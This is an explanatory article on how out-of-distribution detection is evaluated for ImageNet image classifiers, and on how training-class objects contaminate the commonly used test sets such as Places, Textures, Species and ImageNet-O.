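# Training-class objects in the test sets for out-of-distribution detection

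## How out-of-distribution detection is tested on ImageNet

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained classifier belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. Researchers mostly study it with photographs. They add a rule for rejecting images to an image classifier and measure how often it rejects the right ones. This requires a collection of images that show none of the training classes, which is hard to find. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked samples from the commonly used collections by hand and found that in some of them more than half the images show an object from a training class.

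### Why a classifier needs a separate score

An image classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 possible answers, and "none of these" is not among them. For an image $x$ the network computes one number per class, the logits $o_1, \dots, o_{1000}$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{\exp(o_k)}{\sum_c \exp(o_c)}$$

People read $q_k$ as the probability of class $k$, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest value. The classifier also assigns one of the 1,000 classes to a photograph of something outside them, often with a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential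 in the softmax formula, which can turn a small increase in one logit into a large change in the output, so the probabilities are seldom close to equal, even for a meaningless input.

A detector therefore also computes a single number for each image, the detector score, which should be higher when the image looks more like the training classes. The detector rejects images that score below a chosen threshold. Depending on the application, the system may then request human help, switch to a safe state, or make no prediction.

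The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which reuses the classifier's own output:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k q_k(x)$$

MSP can work as a detection score even if it is not an accurate probability, because a detector only needs familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones. In the noise experiment, a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and describes MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was still not trivial to beat five years later.

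Three other scores are very common, and Bitterwolf and colleagues give formulas for all of them. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\log \sum_c \exp(o_c)$. Unlike the softmax probabilities, it changes when the same constant is added to every logit. For example, in a three-class network, logits of 5, 3 and 1 and logits of 1, −1 and −3 both give an MSP of 0.87, but their energy scores are 5.14 and 1.14.

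The Mahalanobis score uses an image's features, the list of numbers from which the network's last layer computes the logits. It averages the features of the training images in each class, and the score of a new image is the negative of the distance from its features to the nearest class average. The distance is scaled by the features' covariance, so a deviation counts for less in directions where training images vary a lot.

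ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. It measures the part of an image's features that falls outside the main directions of variation in the training data, and converts the length of that part into a logit for an invented extra class. The less probability the extra class receives, the higher the image's score.

None of these scores requires retraining the classifier, so a researcher can pair any score with any network, and the pairing matters as much as the score. Many scores now exist. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 of them on each of eight networks and groups them by what they are computed from: the logits, the features, both, or logits recomputed after trimming some of the network's activations or weights.

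### ImageNet and WordNet

The classifier in these tests has usually learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which *ICONIC-444* (2026) calls the field's default in-distribution dataset. ImageNet-1K is the image set of a recognition competition that began in 2010 and is described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, 2026). The test labels are not public, so researchers test on the validation images.

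ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words of the same meaning into synonym sets, or synsets, and links each synset to broader and narrower ones. Each synset stands for one concept, so "crane" has separate synsets for the bird and the machine. ImageNet-1K has a class for each, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes. The links to broader synsets form chains, such as the one from "swan" through "aquatic bird", "bird" and "vertebrate" to "animal".

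ImageNet-21K is the full collection behind the competition, with 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes (WordNet synsets). When the organisers picked the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K from it, they made sure that none was a broader category of another in the WordNet hierarchy. The full collection does include such pairs. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, point out that "chair" and "furniture" are both classes there, and they show two photographs of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal". Several OOD test sets draw their images from the classes that the organisers did not pick, and because the rule applied only among the 1,000 chosen classes, these other classes can be broader or narrower versions of the chosen ones.

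Each image also has only one label. ImageNet's collectors searched the web for pictures of a given synset, then asked paid online workers whether each picture contained the object. The workers could not propose a different label. A label is therefore good evidence that the named object is in the image, but almost no evidence about what else the image contains.

### Semantic and covariate shift

"Out-of-distribution" could mean any departure from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two kinds of departure and treats them as independent. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, such as when a system with no class for bicycles encounters one. Covariate shift is a change in how the images look or were collected while the classes stay the same, such as when the system has to work at night.

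The task is to detect semantic shift, meaning the appearance of new classes. A murky night photograph of a sea lion still shows an ImageNet-1K class, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) stress the distinction between new classes and other changes to the images in *Open-Set Recognition*, which covers a related task where the system must also classify the accepted images correctly. They built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to measure only the response to new classes. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found training-class objects in 41.6% of the images they sampled from its hard split and 53.4% of those from its easy split.

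Most tests mix the two kinds of shift, intentionally or not. According to *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), a widely used setup takes its in-distribution images from the ImageNet validation set and its OOD images from four unrelated collections: iNaturalist (wildlife photographs, of which only plants are used), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns). Images from different collections differ in more than their classes, and Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that a detector can score well by exploiting those other differences, without responding to the new classes at all.

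### Ten images, two numbers

Accuracy is a bad summary of a detector because it depends on the mix of test images. If nine in ten are in-distribution, a detector that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this problem and proposed the AUROC, which does not depend on the mix. Researchers now report it together with a second measure, FPR95. The table illustrates both with a toy test of ten images, five in-distribution and five out-of-distribution, and invented MSP scores. Quotation marks in the table enclose the label an image had in its source collection.

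| Image | Side of the test | MSP | Decision at 0.47 | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sea lion" | in-distribution | 0.98 | accept | correct |
| "striped" | out-of-distribution | 0.94 | accept | error |
| "mushroom" | in-distribution | 0.91 | accept | correct |
| "orange" | in-distribution | 0.84 | accept | correct |
| "burrito" | in-distribution | 0.66 | accept | correct |
| "doughnut" | out-of-distribution | 0.52 | accept | error |
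| "hay" | in-distribution | 0.47 | accept | correct |
| "fireworks" | out-of-distribution | 0.38 | reject | correct |
| "stapler" | out-of-distribution | 0.25 | reject | correct |
| "sweet pea" | out-of-distribution | 0.12 | reject | correct |

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The threshold is the highest score that still accepts at least 95% of the in-distribution images. Accepting four of the five images here would give only 80%, so the threshold must accept all five and is therefore the lowest of their scores, 0.47 for the hay. On the full ImageNet validation set, the threshold accepts 47,500 images and rejects the 2,500 with the lowest scores. FPR95 is then the fraction of OOD images that also reach the threshold, so lower is better. Two of the five do, the "striped" picture and the doughnut, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

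In practice, thresholds can be surprisingly low. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a Vision Transformer with the older ResNet-50, and the threshold for both was an MSP of 38%. An image could therefore be accepted as in-distribution even when the network assigned more than half its probability to classes other than the one it predicted.

AUROC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of accepted in-distribution images against the share of accepted OOD images as the threshold slides from top to bottom, and FPR95 amounts to reading off one point on it. The area under the whole curve has a simpler meaning, the probability that a random in-distribution image outscores a random OOD image, with ties counting half:

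$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_{\text{in}} = S_{\text{out}})$$

The toy test has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The sea lion scores higher than all five OOD images. The mushroom, the orange and the burrito each score higher than all but "striped", and the hay scores higher than three. The in-distribution image therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

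The same change can affect FPR95 and AUROC differently. If the hay had scored 0.20 instead of 0.47, the threshold would drop, the fireworks and the stapler would also be accepted, and FPR95 would double to 80%. Only two more pairs would be ranked wrongly, so AUROC would fall to 0.72. With five images this is an extreme case, but FPR95 always depends on the lowest-scoring in-distribution images, while AUROC averages over all of them. Neither metric measures whether the classifier labels an accepted image correctly, so a burrito classified as a bagel still counts as correctly accepted.

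### What both numbers assume

In the last column of the table, "error" and "correct" depend entirely on the second column, which records where an image came from. Every image from the OOD side should be rejected, so accepting one counts as a false positive. This is fair only if none of those images contains an object from any of the 1,000 training classes, even in the background. Someone has to check this by looking at the images, because it can't be determined from either formula.

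The "striped" picture is labelled correctly, but it shows a zebra, and "zebra" is an ImageNet-1K class. Its label comes from Textures, a dataset of 5,640 images sorted by 47 surface patterns, which was made for research on recognising textures and later borrowed as an OOD test set. "Striped" is not an ImageNet-1K class, so the picture counts as OOD by its label. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pictures in the "striped" category often show a zebra's stripes.

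Suppose the toy picture is one of these. The network recognised the zebra and gave it a probability of 0.94, so the detector correctly accepted the image, but the test counts this as a false positive. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this a false "false positive". Now suppose a weaker network misses the zebra and scores the picture at 0.30, with the other nine scores unchanged. Its detector rejects a training-class image, and the test counts that as a success. Of the four pictures that are truly OOD, both detectors accept only the doughnut, so the true FPR95 is 25% for both, but the test reports 40% for the network that recognised the zebra and 20% for the one that missed it.

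## When an image counts as out-of-distribution

Most people would agree that a zebra photograph is in-distribution for a network with a zebra class. Other cases are less clear, so anyone counting the contaminated images in a test set first needs a rule for deciding them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use a strict definition, under which an image is out-of-distribution if it contains no object from any training class, in either the foreground or the background. They present this as the assumption that existing tests rely on.

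An image that contains a training-class object is in-distribution, even if current networks can't find the object. One example is a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is an ImageNet-1K class, so the photograph is in-distribution. A ResNet-50 did not recognise anything in it with high confidence, but a Vision Transformer (ViT) recognised the pole. If a test set keeps images whose training-class objects today's networks miss, it will penalise later networks that recognise those objects.

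### The keyword rule

Applying the definition requires deciding what belongs to each class, but ImageNet's class names are imprecise. The keywords in a class's synset are synonyms only in some contexts. The orangutan class has four: "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The first three cover every orangutan, but *Pongo pygmaeus* is the scientific name of the Bornean species alone, so a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first three.

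Bitterwolf and colleagues do not count an image as OOD if it fits any keyword of any training class. Their reason is that ImageNet's collectors searched the web with variations of each keyword, so many of its images fit one keyword of their class without fitting all of them. For example, they exclude Sumatran orangutans from the test set because a network may well have seen some in training under the label "orangutan", and penalising it for accepting another one would be unfair.

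The rule does not cover animals that merely look like a training class. The northern elephant seal resembles a sea lion, which is an ImageNet-1K class, but sea lions have external ears and elephant seals do not, among other biological differences. None of the class's keywords fits the elephant seal, so it can be used as an OOD class. The researchers based such decisions on dictionaries and WordNet's definitions, and in difficult cases on sources such as Wikipedia.

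How hard a class is for the network doesn't affect whether its images count as out-of-distribution. The detector with the best average result in their experiments, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal photographs as in-distribution. It is fair to count these acceptances as errors, because the difference between a fur seal and a sea lion is visible in the photographs. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

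A class name may also fail to describe what a network has learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and then a cat is only an unusual example of the first class. The strict definition goes by the class names, so the cat still counts as out-of-distribution. A test that compares many networks has little choice but to use the names, since each network may draw the boundary between classes differently.

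### Images that nobody can place

Some images remain unclear under any rule. A viola falls outside the ImageNet-1K class "violin", but Yang and colleagues point out that people can hardly tell the two instruments apart without comparing their sizes side by side. So a photograph labelled "viola" may well show a violin. They describe a similar problem with landscapes, where many pictures of a "basin", which is not a training class, look the same as pictures of a "lakeside", which is.

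Some awkward pairs of classes are still clear under the strict definition. Nearly all ImageNet-21K photographs of an aqualung, a breathing apparatus, show a diver wearing it. Because "scuba diver" is a training class, these photographs are in-distribution, even though "aqualung" and "scuba diver" mean different things.

Bitterwolf and colleagues leave unclear images out, both when they build a test set and when they audit one. In an audit they also skip images that fit only some of a class's keywords. If they came across a Sumatran orangutan in somebody else's test set, it would count neither as contamination nor as a proper OOD image. The keyword rule thus gives detectors the benefit of the doubt in a new test set, and gives the makers of existing test sets the benefit of the doubt in an audit. The contamination rate covers only the images that they could place:

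$$p = \frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of images that show a training-class object and $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number that do not. Too few images were unclear for leaving them out to distort the rate much. The largest share was 6.7%, or about 27 of the 400 images sampled from Places, the scene collection. Of the other 373 images, 59.5%, or about 222, showed a training-class object. The rate would drop to 55.5% if all the unclear images were OOD and rise to about 62% if they all contained training classes, so more than half the sample is contaminated in either case.

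### A flying fox with oranges

The strict definition is hardest to accept for a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. The photograph counts as in-distribution because "orange" is an ImageNet-1K class, even though no class covers the flying fox. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran it through the same two networks as the desert road. The ViT predicted "orange" with a probability above the threshold, so its detector accepted the image. The ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with a probability below the threshold, so its detector rejected it.

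The photograph is in-distribution under the strict definition, so the ViT's detector is right and the ResNet-50's detector is wrong. But the ResNet-50's detector blocked a wrong answer, while the ViT's answer did not account for the animal that is the photograph's main subject. Three other definitions treat the case differently, and each is useful for some purposes.

**By main object.** Under this definition, the photograph is out-of-distribution because its subject is a flying fox. The definition suits a system that gives every picture a single label, such as one that sorts wildlife photographs by species, where "orange" would be a useless answer. It is hard to apply to scenes, which often have no main object. It also leaves more images counted as contaminated than one might expect. When a "striped" picture shows a zebra, the zebra is usually the subject, and hay is an important part of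 a picture of a hayfield.

Yang and colleagues describe classification by source label as the classical approach. An image is in-distribution if it comes from one of the training classes in its source collection, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Nobody has to look at the image, and the answer is the same for every network. They connect this approach with data collection and with continual learning, where a system keeps adding new classes. It makes sense to flag the flying fox for those purposes, whatever is behind it. However, this works only if the label names something new. The zebra in a "striped" picture is no use to a system that needs new classes, because zebra is already a training class.

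A looser definition depends only on which dataset an image comes from. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* says OOD detection methods are tested on images "from different datasets to the training set". Read literally, this makes every image from Textures out-of-distribution, including the zebras. An ordinary photo of a sea lion from another collection would also count as out-of-distribution, and labeling it that way doesn't help in detecting new classes.

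**By whether the classifier errs.** Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should reject whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and predicted class $f(x)$, the correct decision is

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

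*TrustLoRA* (2025) aims to accept only correctly classified inputs from known classes. This goal suits people who run a classifier and need to know when to trust its answers.

Under the failure-based definition, a detector should also reject images of training classes that the classifier misclassifies. The ResNet-50 that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested classifies 80.4% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images correctly, so its detector should reject the other 9,800. The ViT that did best with the Mahalanobis score classifies 86.0% correctly, so its detector should reject 7,000. Under the strict definition, a detector should accept all 50,000.

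Averly and Chao support their argument with images of familiar classes that have an unfamiliar appearance. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other visual styles, a standard ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of the images correctly. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text, classified 60.6% correctly. Accepting all of these images would let through many wrong answers, and rejecting them all would discard many correct ones.

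The drawback is that whether a detector should accept or reject a photograph can depend on the network, so two detectors on different networks are no longer evaluated on the same test.

The definition does not remove contamination in practice either, because someone still has to supply the true class $y$. Averly and Chao take it from the source collection and treat every image from the OOD side as misclassified. Their eight collections for new classes include both splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which are heavily contaminated, and Textures. If a network classifies a zebra in a "striped" picture from Textures as "zebra", it is correct but is counted as wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore hold that contamination violates the assumptions behind both new-class detection and failure detection.

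With a complete list of the objects in each image, the failure-based definition would arguably give the most sensible result for the flying fox. "Orange" is a correct answer and "squirrel monkey" is not, so both detectors made the right decision.

| Definition | ViT answers "orange", detector accepts | ResNet-50 answers "squirrel monkey", detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No training-class object anywhere | correct | error |
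| Main object | error | correct |
| Source label | error | correct |
| Classifier errs, true class from source label | error | correct |
| Classifier errs, all objects listed | correct | correct |

Another dispute concerns images that show a familiar class but are too poor to use. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes in appearance make the classification task ill-posed, and that a detector should then reject the image even though the set of classes has not changed. This conflicts with the strict definition mainly over pictures in which a person can still recognise the object, such as a sea lion, but the network can't. If a picture is so degraded that nobody can tell whether it shows a sea lion, Bitterwolf and colleagues would leave it out as unclear.

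### Why an accepted zebra should not count as an error

The case against contaminated test sets can be written as a short argument:

- The test counts every acceptance of an image from the OOD side as an error, which is fair only if no such image shows a training-class object.
- If an image does show a training-class object, accepting it is the correct decision.
- Some images on the OOD side show training-class objects.
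- Therefore the test counts some correct decisions as errors, and some wrong rejections as successes.

The opening premise describes how the metrics work. Anyone can check whether training-class objects are present by looking at the images. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, calls it a "quiet assumption" that the supposedly new class is absent, and shows that this assumption is easy to violate in tests with documents and text as well. The premise open to reasonable dispute is that accepting an image is correct whenever it contains a training-class object.

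One reason to doubt the strict definition is that a detector can accept an image for the wrong reason and still count as correct. If the ResNet-50 had been very confident in its prediction of squirrel monkey, its detector would have accepted the photograph. Under the strict definition, this would count as correct because the photograph contains oranges, even though the network never recognised them. This is a real weakness, although it also affects ordinary in-distribution test images, such as the burrito classified as a bagel.

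The more common objection is that a user may care only about the main subject. Someone filing wildlife photographs does not want the flying fox under "orange", even though there are oranges in the picture, so for this user the ViT's detector made a mistake.

That is true, but the existing test sets can't be used as they are to test a detector for this user, because their labels do not record the main subject. "Striped" names a pattern, and the labels in Places name a kind of scene. Somebody would have to mark the subject of each image, which is about as much work as looking for training-class objects. And where a whole source class coincides with a training class, as "hayfield" does with "hay", the images are contaminated for this user as well.

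The objection also applies a standard to OOD images that in-distribution images do not meet. ImageNet's workers confirmed only that the named object was in the picture, not that it was the main subject. A validation photograph labeled "orange" counts as in-distribution even if the oranges are behind something else, and the detector should accept it. A test is inconsistent if it requires the detector to reject the same kind of picture from another collection.

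For most purposes, the choice of definition doesn't matter after a strict cleaning, because the definitions disagree only about images that the cleaning removes. If an image contains no training-class object, its main object is new, and every answer the classifier can give is wrong. All the users described above want the detector to reject it. The exception is an image that counts as familiar only because of a wrong source label. A strictly clean test set is less useful to the wildlife photographer, because it has no flying foxes with oranges behind them and can't show how a detector handles such mixtures. Measuring that requires a separate test in which the main subjects are known.

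### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the detectors themselves are unsuited to the task, which would limit the value of even a clean test set. Scores such as MSP measure how uncertain the network is about which training class to choose, while scores such as Mahalanobis measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images. Detectors need to determine whether the image comes from a different distribution, but the paper argues that a classifier trained only on the training classes has no reason to learn what would reveal this. For example, a network that separates cars from trucks need not learn anything that distinguishes a dog from both.

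They demonstrate this with a small network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. On photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance, because the features of dogs and cats largely overlapped. Contamination is unlikely to explain this result, since dogs belong to none of the training classes.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several training classes, and networks are more uncertain about these than about other ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues also compared these multi-class photographs with images from ImageNet-OOD, the set that Yang and colleagues checked by hand. Scores based on uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. With MSP, this can happen because the classes share the probability. If a picture contains three equally prominent objects from three training classes, the network may give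 each class a probability of about 33%. That is below the 38% threshold in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, so the detector rejects the picture even though the network has recognised every object in it. A detector based on MSP therefore does not measure whether an image contains an object from a training class, which is the criterion in the strict definition.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues report that scores computed from the logits do no better than chance at separating ImageNet images from the "striped" pictures in Textures, and they take this as proof that networks are often confident about OOD images. But the striped pictures often show zebras, which are a training class. A good detector should score a picture of a zebra about the same as an ImageNet photograph, so for such pictures we would expect an AUROC near 0.5. How far this explains the result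 depends on how many of the striped pictures show zebras or other training-class objects, so the experiment can't support much of a conclusion until someone repeats it on cleaned images.

Li and colleagues' most general result does not depend on Textures. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images, which gives it information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five percentage points below perfect. They treat this shortfall as an error that no feature-based score could remove. The experiment sets a limit only for linear classifiers, and the Mahalanobis score isn't linear. The result still suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the features and would remain on a clean test set.

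The two criticisms are compatible. Balachandran compares the position paper with his own finding of a trained class on the OOD side of a test. He notes that a flaw in a test's construction can be removed, whereas the limitation Li and colleagues describe can't. The same holds for contaminated images. Removing the zebras does not teach a classifier about dogs, but while the zebras remain in the test, nobody can tell from an accepted image which of the two problems led the classifier to accept it.

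## How training classes get into the test sets, and how often

Most OOD test sets for ImageNet began as image collections made for another purpose. Researchers usually compare a collection's class names with the 1,000 names in ImageNet-1K and keep the classes that look new. This check can miss training-class objects because classes with different names can overlap, and because a photograph can show things that its label does not mention.

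### Overlapping classes and stray objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues call contamination categorical when a whole source class coincides with a training class or falls under it. Their main example is the Places category "hayfield", because "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Nearly every picture in such a category is in-distribution. Someone who knows both class lists well can find the problem without looking at the images and fix it by deleting the category.

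Incidental contamination occurs when the source class is new but a particular image also shows a training-class object, such as an airplane in a picture labelled "sky". The object can also be in the foreground. Some photographs labelled "table knife", which is not a training class, also show a plate, and "plate" is a training class. A single object can also fit both labels, like the zebra in a picture labelled "striped". Comparing class names does not detect any of these cases. Deleting the "table knife" class would also remove the pictures without a plate, so somebody has to look at each image.

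Some test categories don't share a name with any training class but still consist mostly of training-class objects. For example, the Places category "underwater" mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both ImageNet classes. An underwater photograph could show only water and unfamiliar fish, but deleting the whole category is probably sensible.

### Places, Textures and Species

Huang and Li (2021) introduced the widely used setup with iNaturalist plants, SUN, Places and Textures in *MOS* to test detectors on larger and more realistic images than earlier work had used. They hand-picked 50 scene categories from Places that they described as "not present in ImageNet-1k" and drew 10,000 images from them at random. They had noticed that SUN shares categories with ImageNet, so they chose 50 nature-related categories from SUN, such as "forest" and "iceberg". They took 110 plant classes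 from iNaturalist and used all of Textures.

The Places test set uses carefully chosen scene categories, but these name places, and pictures of a place can show objects from the training classes. Pictures of a "hayfield" or "cornfield" show hay or corn, which are both ImageNet classes, even though the category names differ from the class names. "Lagoon" overlaps with the ImageNet classes "seashore" and "lakeside", and pictures of the "ocean" mostly show a seashore. These overlaps help explain the contamination rate of 59.5% for Places.

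That rate applies to the 50 selected categories. *Places365*, the full scene collection, has many more, and *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that another research group tested ImageNet detectors on it without selecting categories. So two papers that report results on "Places" may have used different images.

The same two researchers selected the plants in the same way, and only 2.5% were contaminated. This is likely because ImageNet-1K has very few plant classes, and a close-up of a flower leaves little room for other objects. Selecting by name can therefore work when the source is narrow and has little in common with the training classes.

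Textures images are categorized by pattern, but a pattern has to be on something, and that can be an object from a training class. The researchers who introduced the ViM score in 2022 noticed part of the overlap and removed four of the 47 categories: "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled", which match the ImageNet classes for bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals. Bitterwolf and colleagues found contamination rates of 25.6% before the removal and 20.0% after it.

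The size of the drop is consistent with the number of images removed. Each category has 120 images, so the four removed categories contain 480, or 8.5% of the set. Even if all 480 showed a training-class object, they would account for only about a third of the contamination. The rest is in categories such as "striped", whose names don't suggest that their images contain training-class objects.

The Species test set has a contamination rate of 57.0%. Dan Hendrycks and other researchers proposed it in 2022 for classifiers trained on the full ImageNet-21K. It has 700,000 iNaturalist photographs of 1,316 species, chosen because they were absent from ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-1K is part of ImageNet-21K, so the set should be even less likely to contain training-class objects for a 1,000-class classifier.

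iNaturalist labels go down to the species, while ImageNet often stops at a broader group. Checking iNaturalist names against all 21,000 ImageNet classes therefore misses an overlap when a name is too specific to match any of them. For example, a fungus whose name is not among the 21,000 can still be a mushroom, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Fungi are the largest of the ten groups in Species, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the group largely coincides with the "mushroom" class. Yang and colleagues give a more specific case, a species of agaric in a test for classifiers that have an "agaric" class.

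Errors in the source labels did not cause the contamination. Experts curate iNaturalist's labels, and Bitterwolf and colleagues consider them very reliable. The plants and Species both come from iNaturalist, but the plants are the cleanest set the team checked and Species is among the worst.

### When both lists come from WordNet

Other test sets take their images from ImageNet-21K. This helps the test because the training and test images come from the same collection process and differ less in general appearance. It should also make overlap easier to find, since WordNet records which classes are broader or narrower than others. But several of these sets exclude only the 1,000 training classes themselves.

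Some of the remaining classes are narrower versions of training classes. ImageNet-1K-OOD, which is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' hand-checked ImageNet-OOD, has 1,000 classes drawn at random from the rest of ImageNet-21K. They include "king vulture" and "bobwhite quail", but "vulture" and "quail" are training classes, so every correctly labelled picture of a king vulture is in-distribution.

Test sets also include broader versions of training classes. "Frozen dessert" is not a training class, but "ice cream" is, and a picture labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream. Only some of the images in these broader classes are contaminated.

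Direct relatives of this kind are common. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) counted 1,589 other ImageNet classes that are immediate parents or children of a training class in WordNet. That is 7.6% of the 20,845 classes outside ImageNet-1K, so a random selection would draw about 8% of its classes from this group. Bitterwolf and colleagues found training-class objects in 32.1% of the images from ImageNet-1K-OOD. Even if every image from the parent and child classes were contaminated, those classes would account for only about a quarter of the contaminated images.

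Some of the overlap comes from more distant relatives, which a program could also find by following the links further. But WordNet does not link every pair of classes that overlap. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite "police dog", which is neither above nor below any other dog class in the hierarchy. Most pictures labelled "police dog" show a German shepherd, which is a training class. "Alley cat" overlaps with the cat classes in the same way. Yang and colleagues add "herbivore", which contains pictures of cattle, although WordNet places neither class above the other.

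"German shepherd" names a breed, whereas "police dog" names a job, "alley cat" a way of life, and "herbivore" a diet. The same animal can be both a German shepherd and a police dog, though neither is a kind of the other. Removing every ancestor and descendant of the training classes therefore leaves such pairs in place, and it doesn't remove incidental contamination either.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that people need to check the images to make a test set that is both clean and challenging. A program that reliably found training-class objects in difficult images would already be the detector that the test is supposed to evaluate.

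### Distance in the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze et al. (2022) built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how different the new classes were from the familiar ones. It uses WordNet more than the other sets do, but its ImageNet part is still heavily contaminated.

Vaze and colleagues started from a processed version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes and removed the 1,000 training classes. For each remaining class $u$ they added up its distances to all the training classes:

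$$D(u) = \sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u, c)$$

Here $d(u, c)$ is the number of links on the path between the two classes in the WordNet tree. They sorted the classes by this total and selected two groups of 1,000. The group closer to the training classes became the hard split and the more distant group the easy split, each with 50,000 images.

The procedure has no step for excluding broader or narrower classes, and the total does not do that job. Take a class $u$ directly below a training class $c^*$, such as "rainbow lorikeet", which is in the benchmark, below "lorikeet". No other training class lies below $c^*$, because ImageNet-1K's organisers ruled that out. Every path from $u$ to a training class therefore starts with the link up to $c^*$, and each of the 1,000 distances is exactly one link longer than it would be from $c^*$ itself:

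$$D(u) = D(c^*) + 1000$$

So the average distance grows by one link, though a few WordNet classes have more than one parent, which complicates the sum slightly. Whether the rainbow lorikeet counts as close or distant depends almost entirely on how far "lorikeet" is from the other 999 training classes. If a training class is far from most of the others in the tree, its subclasses are too, and they can end up in the easy split even though every picture of them is in-distribution.

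The smallest of the 1,000 distances would have been a better warning sign than the sum, because it is 1 for every direct parent or child of a training class. A cutoff of 1 would still miss grandchildren, and a higher cutoff would start to remove sibling classes, which are often the most useful test cases.

Vaze and colleagues note that one object can have labels at several levels. An elephant, for example, is also a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. But they used the hierarchy to measure difficulty, and assumed that a class outside ImageNet-1K was new.

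The easy split is more contaminated than the hard one, at 53.4% against 41.6%, even though its classes are more distant from the training classes. The gap of 11.8 percentage points is more than three times its standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The formula shows how overlapping classes can get into the easy split, but not why that split is the more contaminated one. Incidental objects may be part of the reason.

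### Confident images in ImageNet-O

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O by selecting individual images as well as classes. They wanted OOD images that existing classifiers would confidently mistake for familiar ones. They deleted the images of the 1,000 training classes from the full ImageNet collection, ran the rest through a ResNet-50, and kept those that the network assigned to a training class with high confidence. From these, they selected visually clear images by hand until they had 2,000.

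Graduate students spent several months building ImageNet-O and a companion dataset, and they memorised the class list because many photographs show more than one class. Even so, Yang and colleagues point to ImageNet-O images of "pastry dough", which falls under the training class "dough". Bitterwolf and colleagues list "analytical balance", which overlaps with "scale", and "pickle", which overlaps with "cucumber", and found a contamination rate of 20.2%.

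The confidence rule could have let more training-class objects into the test set. It was meant to find images that the network confidently misclassifies, but a network is also confident when it is right. If the network labels a picture of pastry dough "dough" with a probability of 0.95, the label is correct and the picture still passes the filter. A picture with no training-class object passes only if the network confidently mislabels it.

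Suppose a pool of 1,000 images includes 100 that show a training-class object. If the network is confident about 60% of those and 10% of the other 900, then 60 contaminated and 90 clean images pass. The contamination rate has risen from 10% to 40%. In general, if a share $p$ of the pool is contaminated, and the network is confident about a share $a$ of the contaminated images and a share $b$ of the clean ones, the rate after filtering is

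$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

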